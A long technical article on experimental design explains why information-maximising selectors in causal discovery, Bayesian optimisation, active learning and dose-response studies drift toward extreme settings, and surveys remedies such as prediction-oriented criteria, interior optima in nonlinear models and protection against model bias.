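Some experimenters have to decide which variable to disturb as well as how much. For example, a biologist may want to find out which genes in a cell regulate which others. Researchers describe such a system with a causal graph and a set of equations. An arrow in the graph from one variable to another means the first directly affects the second, and the equations give the size and shape of each effect. Several graphs may fit passive observations equally well. An intervention can distinguish between them because it cuts a variable off from its usual causes, so the only other variables that respond are those the disturbed variable affects.

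Earlier methods generally chose only the variable and set it to an arbitrary value such as 0, according to Tigas, Annadani and colleagues (2022), in *Interventions, Where and How?*. Their own method also chooses the value. Each round has four steps:

1. Fit a sample of candidate causal models, each with its own graph and equations, to the data collected so far.
2. Take one variable and a trial value, simulate the intervention in every candidate model, and estimate the mutual information between the outcome and the unknown model. The score is high where the candidates disagree about what will happen.
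3. Try a few more values of the same variable, using Bayesian optimisation. This is a search method for functions that are expensive to evaluate, which fits a model to the scores found so far and uses it to decide where to look next.
4. Do the same for all the other variables, then run the intervention with the highest score.

The search in the third step covers a fixed range from $-k$ to $k$. A linear model needs this limit because its expected information gain has no maximum. If one variable affects another with an unknown slope, setting the first to $v$ gives $\tfrac12\log_2(1+v^2\tau^2/\sigma^2)$ bits, which keeps growing as $v$ moves away from zero. Mutual information therefore can't be used to choose $k$. Tigas and colleagues suggest choosing the range to suit the application, for instance to keep doses within limits.

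In simulations with 50 variables and nonlinear effects, optimising the intervention's value produced more accurate causal graphs than setting it to 0, which in turn did better than drawing it at random from values seen in the data. Tigas and colleagues suspect that the model already has a good deal of information about regions with plenty of data, so interventions there reveal less. That would fit a preference for unusual values, but it's a weak explanation for why 0 did better than random values. The noise in their simulations is centred on zero, so 0 would normally be one of the most common values for a variable without causes.

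Setting the first variable to 0 can be useful for another reason, even though the one-slope formula gives it a score of zero. Holding a cause fixed removes the variation it normally passes on to its effects. If the second variable varies less when the experimenter fixes the first, this is evidence of an arrow from the first to the second. The formula omits this evidence because it assumes the arrow exists and only measures what a run reveals about its strength.

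Tigas and colleagues do not report how often their method chose values close to $-k$ or $k$. Their results show that the value matters, but not that the largest one is best. They also tested the choice of variable on simulated gene networks, where each intervention switched off one gene by setting its activity to 0. This is itself an extreme setting, because a gene's activity cannot be negative. Their method clearly beat a random choice of genes in some networks, but the random choice remained competitive in others.

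A different criterion may still favour extreme interventions. *Bayesian Intervention Optimization for Causal Discovery* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) considers the narrower question of whether one variable affects another at all. Its method chooses the intervention value most likely to produce evidence that is both strong and correct, where strong can mean that the data are at least ten times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other. In the paper's simulations, this method often reached the right answer faster than information gain when there was no effect, and did about as well when there was one.

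In the yes-or-no example above, a single run has about a 4% chance of producing evidence that strong for the true answer at a setting of 1, 44% at 2 and 92% at 4. So this criterion also favours larger settings until the answer is nearly certain. In the simulations of Wang and colleagues, the effect followed the curve $2\tanh(x)$, which levels off and is above 99% of its maximum by $x = 3$, so larger values could add very little under either criterion.

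### Why flexible models send runs to the boundary

In a straight-line model, a measurement at one setting gives information about every other setting. Many automatic selectors instead use a Gaussian process, which treats the whole response curve as unknown. The curve's height at each setting has a normal distribution, and a function called the kernel gives the covariance between the heights at any two settings. This covariance usually shrinks as the settings get further apart, so a measurement reveals a lot about nearby settings and almost nothing about remote ones.

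Take the kernel $k(x,x') = e^{-(x-x')^2}$, with a noise variance of 1. After a single run at $x_0$, the variance of the curve's height at another setting $x$ is

$$v(x) = k(x,x) - \frac{k(x,x_0)^2}{k(x_0,x_0)+1} = 1 - \tfrac12 e^{-2(x-x_0)^2}.$$

After one measurement, the remaining variance $v$ is 0.5 at the measured setting, 0.93 at a distance of 1 and 0.9998 at a distance of 2. The next run gives $\tfrac12\log_2(1+v)$ bits, which is 0.29 bits for repeating the measurement, 0.48 for moving one unit away and 0.50 for moving two. Moving farther adds almost no information. Unlike the straight-line model, a Gaussian process of this kind limits how much information a single run can give.

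Even so, selectors that use it tend to choose settings on the boundary. The variance is highest at the settings furthest from the data, and in a box-shaped region those are often the corners. An optimiser picks the highest-scoring setting even when the margin is tiny.

Most of the evidence for this comes from Bayesian optimisation, which searches for the setting with the best outcome. Information is only a means to that end, but the usual methods favour uncertain settings so that the search doesn't settle too early. *Correcting Boundary Over-Exploration Deficiencies in Bayesian Optimization with Virtual Derivative Sign Observations* (Siivola, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) reported that over-exploration of the boundary had received little systematic study. It proposed a remedy for cases where the experimenter believed that the best setting was inside the boundary. Whenever the optimiser proposed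 a setting very close to the boundary, the algorithm skipped the experiment, added an artificial observation that the function gets worse towards the boundary, and generated a new proposal. On random test functions in three dimensions, this worked at least as well as the standard method. It did slightly worse when the best setting was on the boundary.

This remedy would help much less when the selector chooses measurements to learn about the whole curve. As Siivola and colleagues note, an artificial observation about the direction of the slope does not reduce the variance the way a real measurement does. The boundary would remain the most uncertain place, so the selector would still favour measuring there.

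In *How Many Initial Points Does Bayesian Optimization Need?*, Cheon, Odgers and colleagues (2026) measured how much these experiments at the boundary can slow a search. They drew one random function on a three-dimensional grid with whole-number settings from −5 to 5 in each dimension, which gives 1,331 possible experiments. The search began with randomly chosen points, then used a standard criterion, expected improvement, to choose each new point until it found the best setting. The model had exactly the right kernel, so a mistaken model can't explain the results. They repeated the search 100,000 times for each number of initial points.

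The search took about 94 evaluations in total with one initial point, 76 with 16, which was the minimum, and 81 with 35. Excluding the initial points, it took about 93, 60 and 46. In three searches that Cheon and colleagues plotted, each from a single initial point, many of the early evaluations were at corners, although the best setting was well inside. Scattered initial points lower the uncertainty everywhere, including near the corners, which makes the search less likely to go there. Cheon and colleagues suggest this as the reason that more initial points shorten the guided part of the search, an explanation that fits their results but isn't proven. The best number of initial points depends on the problem, and was only about three in a four-dimensional test with a different function.

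Their kernel shows how little a selector may gain by choosing a corner. Suppose the only measurement so far is in the middle of the grid, and the selector picks the setting with the highest variance. The variance is 1 far from any data and already 0.99998 four units from the middle, but the selector will still pick a corner, almost nine units away. A setting only 2.2 units from the middle is within 1% of the maximum variance. A rule that took the mildest setting with a score within 1% of the best would therefore avoid the corner with almost no loss in score. The rule makes very little difference for the straight line, where it would pick a setting of about 9.8 if the limit is 10.

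Thompson sampling and planning two steps ahead also reduced the problem for Cheon and colleagues. Thompson sampling draws one plausible curve at random from the model and tests that curve's best setting, which is usually away from the edges. Its total cost hardly depended on the number of initial points, but it was higher than that of the other methods in their tests. Planning ahead helps when the goal is to find an optimum, because a visit to a corner uses up an evaluation that could have gone to a more promising setting. When the only goal is to learn about the curve, a visit to a corner may waste nothing, since even the best set of settings, planned all at once, tends to be as spread out as possible.

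A pure information selector also responds to results differently from these searches. In a search for the best outcome, a poor result makes nearby settings less attractive. But as Krause, Singh and Guestrin (2008) point out in *Near-Optimal Sensor Placements in Gaussian Processes*, the variance of a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel doesn't depend on the measured values. The same is true of the straight-line model with normal distributions. A selector that uses only variance could therefore choose all its settings before the first run. This is convenient for a reviewer, who can inspect the list in advance, but it also means that an alarming result at the first corner won't stop the selector from trying the second.

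### Sensors along the walls

Krause and colleagues studied where to put sensors, such as thermometers in an office. A common method adds each new sensor where the model is most uncertain, given the sensors already in place. This puts the sensors far apart and often close to the walls. A sensor provides information about the area around it, and about half of the area around a sensor on a straight wall is outside the room, so some of the information is wasted.

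The method in effect minimises the uncertainty about all the places without a sensor, so it can favour a place just because putting a sensor there removes that place's uncertainty from what is counted. Suppose the temperature in one corner varies a lot but is unrelated to the temperature anywhere else. The corner would score highly because a sensor there would remove a large uncertainty, even though it would reveal nothing about the rest of the room.

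Krause and colleagues argue for a different criterion, the mutual information between the places with sensors and the places without. A sensor's score then depends only on how much it reveals about other places, and in a small example this criterion put the sensors in central positions. They compared the two criteria on temperatures from a laboratory with 46 working sensors and on daily rainfall from 167 areas in Washington and Oregon. Mutual information gave better predictions in almost all cases, and for rainfall the older criterion often needed several more sensors to do equally well. One argument against mutual information is that it needs a good model of the whole area, not just the chosen places, which can be hard to get from little data.

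The reason for placing a thermometer by the wall can be the same as the reason for giving a dose at the limit. In a linear model with equal, independent noise, choosing the set of measurements whose results are jointly most uncertain also maximises the expected information gain about the parameters. A thermometer by the wall is merely less useful than one in the middle, but an unnecessary dose at the limit could injure someone.

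### Information about parameters and information about predictions

*Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the information about a model grows without limit while the information about the predictions that matter falls to zero. It uses the same Gaussian process as above, with the kernel $e^{-(x-x')^2}$ and a noise variance of 1. The experimenter only needs predictions for settings between 0 and 1, but makes $M$ runs at the settings $M, 2M, \dots, M^2$.

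As $M$ grows, these settings move further apart and their outcomes soon become practically independent. Each outcome has a variance of 2, with 1 from the unknown curve and 1 from the noise. Each run therefore gives $\tfrac12\log_2 2 = \tfrac12$ bit of information about the curve, for a total of about $M/2$ bits.

The run closest to the region of interest is at $M$. Its covariance with the height of the curve at 1 is $e^{-(M-1)^2}$, which shrinks extremely quickly. The information it gives about that height is

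$$-\tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1-\tfrac12 e^{-2(M-1)^2}\right)\ \text{bits},$$

and the other runs add almost nothing to this.

| $M$ | Settings | Information about the whole curve (bits) | Information about the curve at 1 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2, 4 | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 3, 6, 9 | 1.5 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 10, 20, …, 100 | 5.0 | less than $10^{-70}$ |
| 100 | 100, 200, …, 10,000 | 50 | effectively 0 |

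A single run at 0.5 gives 0.26 bits about the curve at 1, far more than any of these designs. But it gives only half a bit about the whole curve, the same as a first run at 10,000. After a run at 0.5, choosing the next run to maximize information about the whole curve leads to a remote setting.

Bickford Smith and colleagues found the same behaviour in active learning, where an algorithm chooses which examples a person should label. Their simulated task was to sort points on a plane into two classes, with a limit of 50 labels and a pool of 100,000 points to choose from. Choosing points by information about the parameters gave much less accurate predictions than choosing them at random. The algorithm tended to pick points at the "extrema of the input space", whether or not they mattered for the task. The pool acts as the permitted region here. Enlarging it could not lower the maximum score,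 but it made the algorithm do worse because a larger pool contains more outlying points.

Their remedy is to specify a target distribution, which describes the inputs for which someone will need predictions. The selector then scores a setting $x$ by the information its outcome $y$ is expected to give about the outcome $y_*$ at a random target setting $x_*$:

$$\mathrm{EPIG}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x_*}\!\left[\,I(y; y_* \mid x, x_*)\,\right].$$

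Here $I$ is mutual information, and EPIG stands for expected predictive information gain. For normal distributions, the term inside the brackets is $-\tfrac12\log_2(1-\rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two outcomes. A remote setting with an uncertain but unrelated outcome has an EPIG of zero.

With the pool of 100,000 points, this criterion used its labels efficiently. On standard classification datasets, it matched or outperformed the parameter-directed criterion. Its advantage was especially clear when the task was to tell handwritten ones from sevens and most of the pool was irrelevant. It also did well without separate information about the target distribution, using target inputs drawn from the pool.

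The effect on safety depends on the model. The table below compares a single run at each of three settings, for the straight line with a known intercept and for the Gaussian process. All the variances are 1, and the aim is to predict a future outcome at a setting of 1.

| Setting of the run | Line: gain about the slope | Line: gain about the outcome at 1 | Gaussian process: gain about the curve | Gaussian process: gain about the outcome at 1 |
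|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 3.33 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 6.64 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

For the Gaussian process, the target makes a run at 10 or 100 worthless, and the selector stays close to the setting that matters. For the line it doesn't. All predictions depend on the same slope, so the best way to predict the effect of a small dose is still to give an enormous one. The target does put a ceiling on the gain, because the future outcome contains noise that no experiment can predict. As a result, going from 10 to 100 adds less than 0.01 bits, but a selector that simply takes the highest score will go to 100 anyway. (With an unknown intercept and a prediction at the centre of the range, even the line gives no reason to go to the limits.)

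Whether a selector that aims to improve predictions avoids extreme interventions therefore depends on the model and the target distribution. The target distribution describes where the predictions will be used, but doesn't limit which experiments can be run. If a drug's label has to describe the effects of an overdose, overdoses belong in the target, and testing them can score well. As with plain information gain, the score doesn't account for side effects.

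## Recognising when the most informative setting is not an extreme one

Many real responses flatten out, unlike a straight line, which keeps rising or falling to the ends of the permitted region. A signal fades to nothing, an enzyme reaches its top speed, and once a dose kills every insect, a larger dose can't kill more. Past that point, a stronger intervention may provide almost no new information, and the most informative setting can lie well inside the region.

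### A test for one unknown parameter

The sensitivity of a prediction is how much it changes when a parameter changes. If the model predicts an average outcome $\eta(x,\theta)$ at the setting $x$, its sensitivity to $\theta$ is the derivative $\partial\eta/\partial\theta$, and one run at $x$ carries the information

$$I(x,\theta) = \frac{\left(\partial\eta/\partial\theta\right)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x)} .$$

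The information from one run, $I$, is the squared sensitivity divided by the noise variance. *On the Number of Support Points of Maximin and Bayesian Optimal Designs* (Braess and Dette, 2007) uses this formula for a family of models that covers normal measurements, counts and yes-or-no outcomes. When the number of runs at the same setting, $n$, is large, the variance of the estimate is roughly $1/(nI)$, so the best setting is the one where $I$ is largest. That setting is extreme only if $I$ peaks on the boundary of the permitted region, which anyone who has the model can check by plotting $I$ over that region.

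For the slope of a line, the sensitivity is $x$, so the ratio is $x^2/\sigma^2$, which keeps increasing toward both ends of the range. The sensitivity for the intercept is 1 everywhere, so the ratio is the same at every setting.

In most nonlinear models the ratio depends on $\theta$. Designs that are best for one guessed value of $\theta$ are called "locally optimal", as in the title of Chernoff (1953), *Locally Optimal Designs for Estimating Parameters*. If several parameters are unknown, each may favour a different setting. The equivalence theorem can still be used to check whether a design is D-optimal, with $f(x)$ replaced by the list of sensitivities, each divided by the standard deviation of the noise.

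### When to measure a fading signal

Suppose a signal starts at 1 and decays as $e^{-\theta t}$, the noise is constant, and the experimenter chooses the time $t$ of the measurement. The sensitivity to the decay rate is $-te^{-\theta t}$, so the information is proportional to $t^2e^{-2\theta t}$. This is zero at the start, when the signal is 1 whatever the rate, and nearly zero much later, when almost no signal is left at any plausible rate. It peaks at $t = 1/\theta$, when 37% of the signal remains. With a rate of 0.1 per hour, the best time is ten hours. *Robust multi-stage model-based design of optimal experiments for nonlinear estimation* (2020) notes that this remains the best time for any number of repeated measurements. If the experiment has to end after six hours, though, the information is still rising at that point, so the best time is six hours.

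If the starting height is also unknown, one measurement time isn't enough. The D-optimal design then takes half the measurements at the earliest permitted time and half $1/\theta$ later, or at the latest permitted time if that comes sooner. *A p-step-ahead sequential adaptive algorithm for D-optimal nonlinear regression design* (2023) credits this result to Box and Lucas (1959). For experimenters who only care about the rate, *Optimal and Adaptive Bayesian Sampling for Non-Linear Parameter Estimation under White Noise* (Bosch and Plenio, 2026) derives a design with about 22% of the measurements at time zero and 78% at $1.28/\theta$. The rate estimate's standard error is about 12% smaller than with equal shares at zero and $1/\theta$.

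### How much substrate to give an enzyme

The Michaelis-Menten model predicts the speed of a reaction from the concentration $s$ of the substrate, the molecule that the enzyme acts on:

$$v = \frac{Vs}{K+s} .$$

Here $V$ is the top speed and $K$ is the concentration that gives half of it. With constant noise, the best concentration $s$ for estimating $V$ alone is the largest available, because the sensitivity $s/(K+s)$ always increases with $s$. For $K$ alone, the size of the sensitivity is $Vs/(K+s)^2$, which peaks at $s = K$. When both are unknown, the D-optimal design has half the runs at the largest permitted concentration $S$ and half at $KS/(2K+S)$, where the reaction runs half as fast as it does at $S$.

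Yousefi and Müller (2021), in *Impact of the error structure on the design and analysis*, computed designs for a real enzyme experiment with substrate concentrations up to 30 and between 0 and 60 of an inhibitor, which slows the reaction. They estimated $K$ as 4.4 under one model of the inhibition and 8.1 under another. In the D-optimal designs, the runs without inhibitor used substrate concentrations of 30 and either 3.3 or 5.2, depending on the model, which is close to what the formula gives. The amount of inhibitor never exceeded about 20, a third of its limit.

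The outer design point stays at the concentration limit as the limit rises, but the gains soon diminish. With $K = 4.4$, raising the limit on $S$ from 30 to 60 is equivalent to adding about 22% more runs, and removing the limit entirely is equivalent to adding only about 50%. An experimenter who wants to estimate only $K$ can also use the limit less often. According to the formulas in *Optimal designs for enzyme inhibition kinetic models* (2017), the best design for $K$ alone puts over 70% of the runs at a concentration of about 2.5 and the rest at 30.

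### Yes-or-no outcomes

Many experiments record only whether something happened, such as whether an insect died. The logistic model gives the probability of a response at dose $x$ as

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+bx)}} .$$

$p$ changes with $a$ at the rate $p(1-p)$, which is also the variance of a yes-or-no outcome. The ratio for $a$ is therefore $p(1-p)$ as well, which is largest at $p = 0.5$. If the slope $b$ is known, every subject should get the dose at which half respond.

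Estimating the slope too requires two doses. Moving them apart helps, as it does for a line, but it also pushes the response rates towards 0 and 1, where each subject provides less information. Take two doses at which $a+bx$ equals $-z$ and $z$. The determinant of the information matrix is proportional to the square of $z\,p(1-p)$, which is largest at $z = 1.543$. Half the runs then go to the dose at which 17.6% of subjects respond and half to the dose at which 82.4% do. Atkinson and Woods (2015), in *Designs for Generalized Linear Models*, use the equivalence theorem to confirm that no other design does better. For the probit model, which replaces the logistic curve with the cumulative normal curve, the design points in Cui (2022), *D-optimal Approximate Design for Binary Regression and Quantal Response in Toxicology Studies*, correspond to response rates of about 13% and 87%.

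These design points are inside the permitted region only if it is wide enough. Their distance from the 50% dose is $1.543/b$, so it grows as the effect gets weaker. If the 50% dose is 0 and the region runs from −1 to 1, the design points for a slope $b$ of 2 are ±0.77, which are inside the region. For a slope of 1 they would be ±1.54, which are outside it, so the selector uses the two ends of the region instead.

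*D-optimal Designs for Multinomial Logistic Models* (2017) gives an example with weak effects. The experiment has 802 units, one factor with four levels, and five ordered outcomes. In the fitted model, the probability of the lowest outcome falls only from 27% at the first level to 21% at the fourth. The D-optimal design puts 401 units at each of these two levels and none at the levels between them. The original experiment, which spread its units almost evenly across the four levels, was 74.7% as efficient. The paper suggests reallocating 2.5% or 5% of the units in the D-optimal design, which makes it less extreme but keeps it highly efficient.

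Expected information gain can also be highest at a middle setting, for a different reason. It cannot exceed the entropy of the outcome, which is at most one bit for a yes-or-no outcome and 2.3 bits for five possible outcomes. Suppose all the vessels in a batch burst at the same unknown pressure, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. A test at 5 yields one bit, a test at 9 yields 0.47 bits, and a test at 10 yields nothing because the vessel is certain to burst. The selector therefore starts at 5 and keeps halving the remaining range.

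In *Experiments for Non-Linear Functions*, Cochran (1972) recalls that the statistician Ronald Fisher published his first solution to a design problem in 1922. The problem was how to estimate the density of tiny organisms in a liquid when the laboratory test showed only whether a sample contained any. A large sample nearly always does and a very small one nearly never does, so Fisher chose a volume that contains 1.59 organisms on average, which leaves about 20% of samples sterile.

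### Noise that grows with the setting

Stronger interventions often make measurements noisier, which can also move the best setting into the interior of the region. In the model $y = bx + \varepsilon$, if the standard deviation of the noise is proportional to $x$, the ratio of sensitivity to noise is constant and every setting is equally good. If the noise variance is $1 + (x/10)^4$, the ratio peaks at $x = 10$. The ratio falls only where the noise grows proportionally faster than the sensitivity. In this model the expected information gain depends on the setting only through this ratio, so it peaks at the same setting.

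Even when noise grows with the dose, the most informative dose may still be an extreme one. For example, the variance of a Poisson count equals its mean $\mu$. If the logarithm of $\mu$ rises linearly with the dose $x$, the squared sensitivity of the mean to the slope is $x^2\mu^2$. Dividing by the variance gives the information about the slope, $x^2\mu$, which still grows with the dose. A selector used to study how many mutations a chemical causes would therefore pick the dose expected to cause the most mutations.

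Changing the assumption about noise can also move the optimal design from the interior to the boundary. Yousefi and Müller repeated their calculations with errors proportional to the reaction speed. Every optimal design then used only corners, with the substrate near zero or at 30 and the inhibitor at 0 or 60. In the model without inhibitor, the ratio for $K$ becomes $1/(K+s)^2$, which is largest at the lowest substrate concentration, where the reaction is very slow but the assumed noise is also very small.

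Yousefi and Müller advise experimenters who are unsure about the noise to assume that it is constant. The two-parameter model supports this advice. With $K = 4.4$ and a lowest concentration of 0.02, the design for proportional noise is only about 2% as efficient as the best one if the noise is actually constant, while the design for constant noise is still about 50% as efficient as the best one if the noise is actually proportional. When a selector chooses settings at the corners, a reviewer should ask what evidence supports its noise model.

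### Choosing settings without knowing the parameters

The best time to take a measurement for estimating a decay rate is one divided by that rate, so choosing the time requires knowing the value the experimenter wants to find. Cochran illustrates this problem with an imagined statistician who promises the best experiment for estimating $\theta$, but only to an experimenter who already knows $\theta$ and so doesn't need the help.

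A wrong guess matters more in one direction than the other. The formula that Braess and Dette give for the decay model yields these values:

| Time of the measurement | Information, compared with the best time |
|---|---|
| One fifth of the best time | 20% |
| Half the best time | 68% |
| Twice the best time | 54% |
| Five times the best time | 0.8% |

The logistic model behaves similarly. Atkinson and Woods found that the design for a slope of 0.5, whose doses are far apart, was only 5.7% efficient if the slope was really 2, while the design for a slope of 2 was 41.5% efficient if the slope was really 0.5. In both models, overshooting loses far more information than undershooting by the same factor, so an experimenter who doesn't know the scale of the response has a statistical reason to start low.

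One remedy is to update the guess after each run. Bosch and Plenio simulated this for a decaying signal, starting with one measurement at time zero and one at $1/\theta$. Their algorithm then alternated between time zero and later times, with about 21% of the measurements at zero. The standard error was up to 25% lower than with evenly spaced measurements. *MaxEnt Queries and Sequential Sampling* reports a similar alternation between zero and roughly $1/\theta$. In one of its simulations, the first measurements were far too early for a signal that took 100 time units to decay, but the algorithm still tracked the signal. Unlike in a linear model, later settings here depend on earlier results, so a cautious first run is weak evidence of how extreme the selector's settings will eventually become.

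If all the runs have to be planned at once, the design must work for a range of parameter values. Braess and Dette compared two criteria for choosing such a design for the decay model, with permitted times from 0 to 1 and a rate between 1 and an upper limit. The Bayesian criterion maximises the logarithm of the information, averaged over the range with all rates equally likely. The maximin criterion maximises the worst-case efficiency over the range, measured relative to the best design for the true rate.

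| Range of possible rates | Bayesian design: times and shares | Maximin design: times and shares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 0.182 (100%) | 0.142 (55%), 0.771 (45%) |
| 1 to 50 | 0.038 (97%), 0.318 (3%) | 0.028 (38%), 0.131 (22%), 0.374 (17%), 0.972 (23%) |
| 1 to 200 | 0.010 (96%), 0.134 (4%) | Six times from 0.007 to 0.856, with 21% at the last |

Braess and Dette proved that, under both criteria, the number of design points grows without bound as the range of rates widens. The growth can be very slow. With rates from 1 to 3,000, the Bayesian design has only four points, and over 95% of the runs are at a single point.

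The two criteria differ greatly in how many runs they place at extreme settings. With rates from 1 to 50, the maximin design places almost a quarter of its measurements near the time limit, in case the decay is very slow. Atkinson and Woods object that such designs often cater to values at the edges of the assumed range, which may be very improbable. Late measurements of a fading signal are harmless, but if the setting is a dose, guarding against poor estimates in an unlikely case could mean giving many subjects a very large dose.

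### Moderate settings with severe effects

An interior design point is moderate only in relation to the permitted region. Atkinson and Woods use the logistic model for a classic 1935 dataset that records deaths among groups of about 60 beetles given eight different levels of an insecticide. The D-optimal design for such an experiment gives half the subjects a lower dose and half a higher dose that kills about four in five. With 100 animals, about 9 would die at the lower dose and 41 at the higher one. Both doses may be a small fraction of the largest dose the equipment can deliver. Enlarging the permitted region would expose a selector that follows the limit, but it would not move these doses.

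The selector chooses these doses because deaths are the data. At a dose that nobody dies from, the outcome is certain and reveals almost nothing about the curve. Even so, the 50% dose isn't the least harmful way to learn. If the slope is known, each subject contributes $p(1-p)$ of information at a cost of $p$ deaths, so the number of deaths for a given amount of information is proportional to $1/(1-p)$. Using a dose that kills 5% instead of 50% takes about 5.3 times as many animals and causes about half as many deaths. Lower doses can't reduce the deaths much further, however many animals the experimenter uses. (This relies on the logistic curve being accurate far from the 50% dose.)

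Choosing doses one subject at a time doesn't necessarily help. In the up-and-down method, which Cochran describes, the experimenter raises the dose by one step after a subject doesn't respond and lowers it by one step after a subject does. The doses gather around the level where half the subjects respond. That may be acceptable when the response is minor, such as a twitch, but trials in patients use rules that aim for much lower rates of serious harm.

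An extreme setting can also be safe. For example, measuring a signal at time zero and filling a test tube with as much substrate as will dissolve are both on the boundary of the permitted region.

With several factors, the measured response can look moderate while the settings are extreme. Suppose one drug makes a response more likely and another makes it less likely, with equally strong effects that add in the logistic model. At the highest doses of both, the effects cancel and the predicted response rate is 50%. Atkinson and Woods computed D-optimal designs for two factors ranging from −1 to 1, and in all four of their examples every design point has at least one factor at a limit. One of these examples matches the two opposing drugs if the scale of one factor is reversed. The optimal designs for it give between 19% and 33% of the subjects the highest dose of both drugs. Predicted response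 rates at all the design points are between 14% and 86%, so a reviewer who checked only those rates would not see that some subjects get both maximum doses.

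## Checking whether the model holds at the extremes

The calculations so far assume that the form of the model is correct and only its parameters are unknown. But an experimenter who fits a straight line seldom knows that the response is straight all the way to the limits. If it isn't, there is model error, which is a difference between the true system and every version of the model under consideration, in this case every possible line. Runs at the two ends, which give the best estimates when the response is straight, can then give poor ones, and the experimenter can't detect the problem from the data those runs produce.

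### What runs at the two ends cannot show

Suppose the true mean outcome is $x^2$, and the experimenter puts half the runs at −1 and half at 1. The mean outcome is 1 at both settings, so the fitted line is flat at 1. The line passes through both group means, so the only scatter left is noise. More runs at these two settings make the experimenter more certain that the mean outcome is 1 everywhere, including at 0, where it is really 0.

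Callahan and Catanach (2026) warn in *On the Misinformation in a Statistical Experiment* that when the model is wrong, the designs it ranks as most informative can lead to "confident but incorrect inferences". *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) points out that more data generally does not fix model error.

A few runs in the middle, known as centre points, would reveal curvature. If the response is $a + bx + cx^2$, with the ends at $x = \pm 1$ and the middle at $x = 0$, its mean is $a + c$ over the two ends and $a$ in the middle, so the difference estimates the curvature $c$. With 16 runs at the ends and 4 in the middle, the standard error of this estimate is $\sigma\sqrt{1/16 + 1/4}$, or $0.56\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. Even a curvature as large as $\sigma$ would be less than two standard errors from zero.

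Repeated runs at one setting differ only by noise, so their scatter measures the noise without relying on the model. A lack-of-fit test compares this scatter with the distances between the group means and the fitted curve. If the means are further from the curve than noise can explain, the model has the wrong form. The test needs repeated runs and more settings than the model has parameters. A two-point design for a line has repeated runs but no third setting, so the test can't be used on it.

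Testing at three settings can also miss errors in the model. The function $x^3 - x$ is zero at −1, 0 and 1, so adding any multiple of it to the response changes none of the three means. With several factors, comparing the corners with the centre estimates only the sum of the factors' curvatures, so it would miss the curvature in a response that curves upwards with temperature and equally downwards with pressure.

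### When bias outweighs variance

Box and Draper (1959), in *A Basis for the Selection of a Response Surface Design*, measured model error and noise on the same scale. They averaged the squared prediction error over the region where the experimenter needs predictions, which is smaller than the region where experiments are possible. This error combines variance, which comes from noise and shrinks as runs accumulate, with bias, which comes from the wrong form of the model and isn't reduced by more runs.

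Their main example is a straight line fitted to a quadratic response, with predictions that matter equally from −1 to 1. Take a design that is symmetric around 0, and let $m$ be the average of its squared settings. The fitted line then has the right slope on average, but its height at 0 is $a + cm$ instead of $a$. The bias at a setting $x$ is therefore $c(m - x^2)$. Squaring it, averaging over the region and adding the average variance gives

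$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1 + \frac{1}{3m}\right) + c^2\left[\left(m - \tfrac13\right)^2 + \tfrac{4}{45}\right].$$

The variance falls as the runs move outwards, but the bias is smallest at $m = 1/3$. The table compares four designs for a true response of $x^2$.

| Design | Average variance ($\sigma^2/n$) | Mean squared bias | Standard error of the curvature ($\sigma/\sqrt n$) |
|---|---|---|---|
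| Half at each of ±1 | 1.33 | 0.533 | Cannot estimate it |
| Half at each of ±0.577 | 2.00 | 0.089 | Cannot estimate it |
| Evenly spread from −1 to 1 | 2.00 | 0.089 | 3.35 |
| One sixth at each of ±1, the rest at 0 | 2.00 | 0.089 | 2.12 |

Moving the runs from ±1 to ±0.577 cuts the mean squared bias by five sixths and raises the average variance by half. This lowers the total mean squared error once the curvature $c$ exceeds about $1.22\,\sigma/\sqrt n$. If the curvature is a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, the two designs break even at 150 runs. Beyond that, the bias matters even more because the variance keeps shrinking. Placing the runs at ±1 minimises the total error only if the curvature is below $0.5\,\sigma/\sqrt n$.

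A lack-of-fit test can't settle which case applies. The most sensitive test for curvature, with half the runs in the middle and a quarter at each end, estimates it with a standard error of $2\sigma/\sqrt n$. A curvature of $1.22\,\sigma/\sqrt n$ is well below that, so a response can easily pass the test and still be curved enough to make the design at ±1 the worse one.

Box and Draper thought experimenters would typically choose a model for which bias and variance contribute about equally to the error. In that case the best root-mean-square distance from the centre is 0.62, close to the 0.58 that minimises bias alone. Even if variance contributes four times as much as bias, the best distance is only 0.72. They concluded that ignoring noise might be a better simplification than ignoring bias. They also admitted that their idea of a typical case was imprecise. Someone with strong evidence for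 a straight line has less reason to follow them.

The distinction between the region where runs are permitted and the region where predictions matter is very important for automatic selectors. Suppose runs are permitted from −10 to 10, but predictions matter only from −1 to 1. A D-optimal selector for a straight-line model puts the runs at ±10. Compared with runs at ±0.577, this halves the average prediction variance, from 2.00 to 1.00. But if the true response is $x^2$, it raises the mean squared bias from 0.089 to over 9,900.

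The bias argument limits a design's average spread but doesn't rule out individual extreme runs. The last design in the table has as little bias as the one at ±0.577, yet a third of its runs are at the limits. Box and Draper would prefer it, because their second requirement was a good chance of detecting that the model is wrong. Keeping runs moderate for safety therefore requires a separate constraint.

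### Protection against more than one kind of curve

The true response can depart from a straight line in ways other than a quadratic. *Jittering and Clustering* (2023) describes designs, derived by the statistician Peter Huber in 1975, that minimise the largest average squared error over a wide class of alternative responses. The class includes responses with narrow spikes at particular settings. If all the runs were at two settings, a spike at either one would badly distort the fitted line, so Huber's designs spread the runs out.

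*Robustness of Newly-Proposed Clustered Design* (Burmaster, 2021) gives the formula for a case where the allowance for bias is about equal to the noise. Runs are about three times as dense at the ends of the range as in the middle, and their root-mean-square distance from the centre is 0.67 on a range from −1 to 1. The design moves towards the two ends if the experimenter trusts the line more, and towards an even spread if they trust it less. *Minimum Variance Designs With Constrained Maximum Bias* takes the related approach of capping the largest bias and minimising the variance under that cap.

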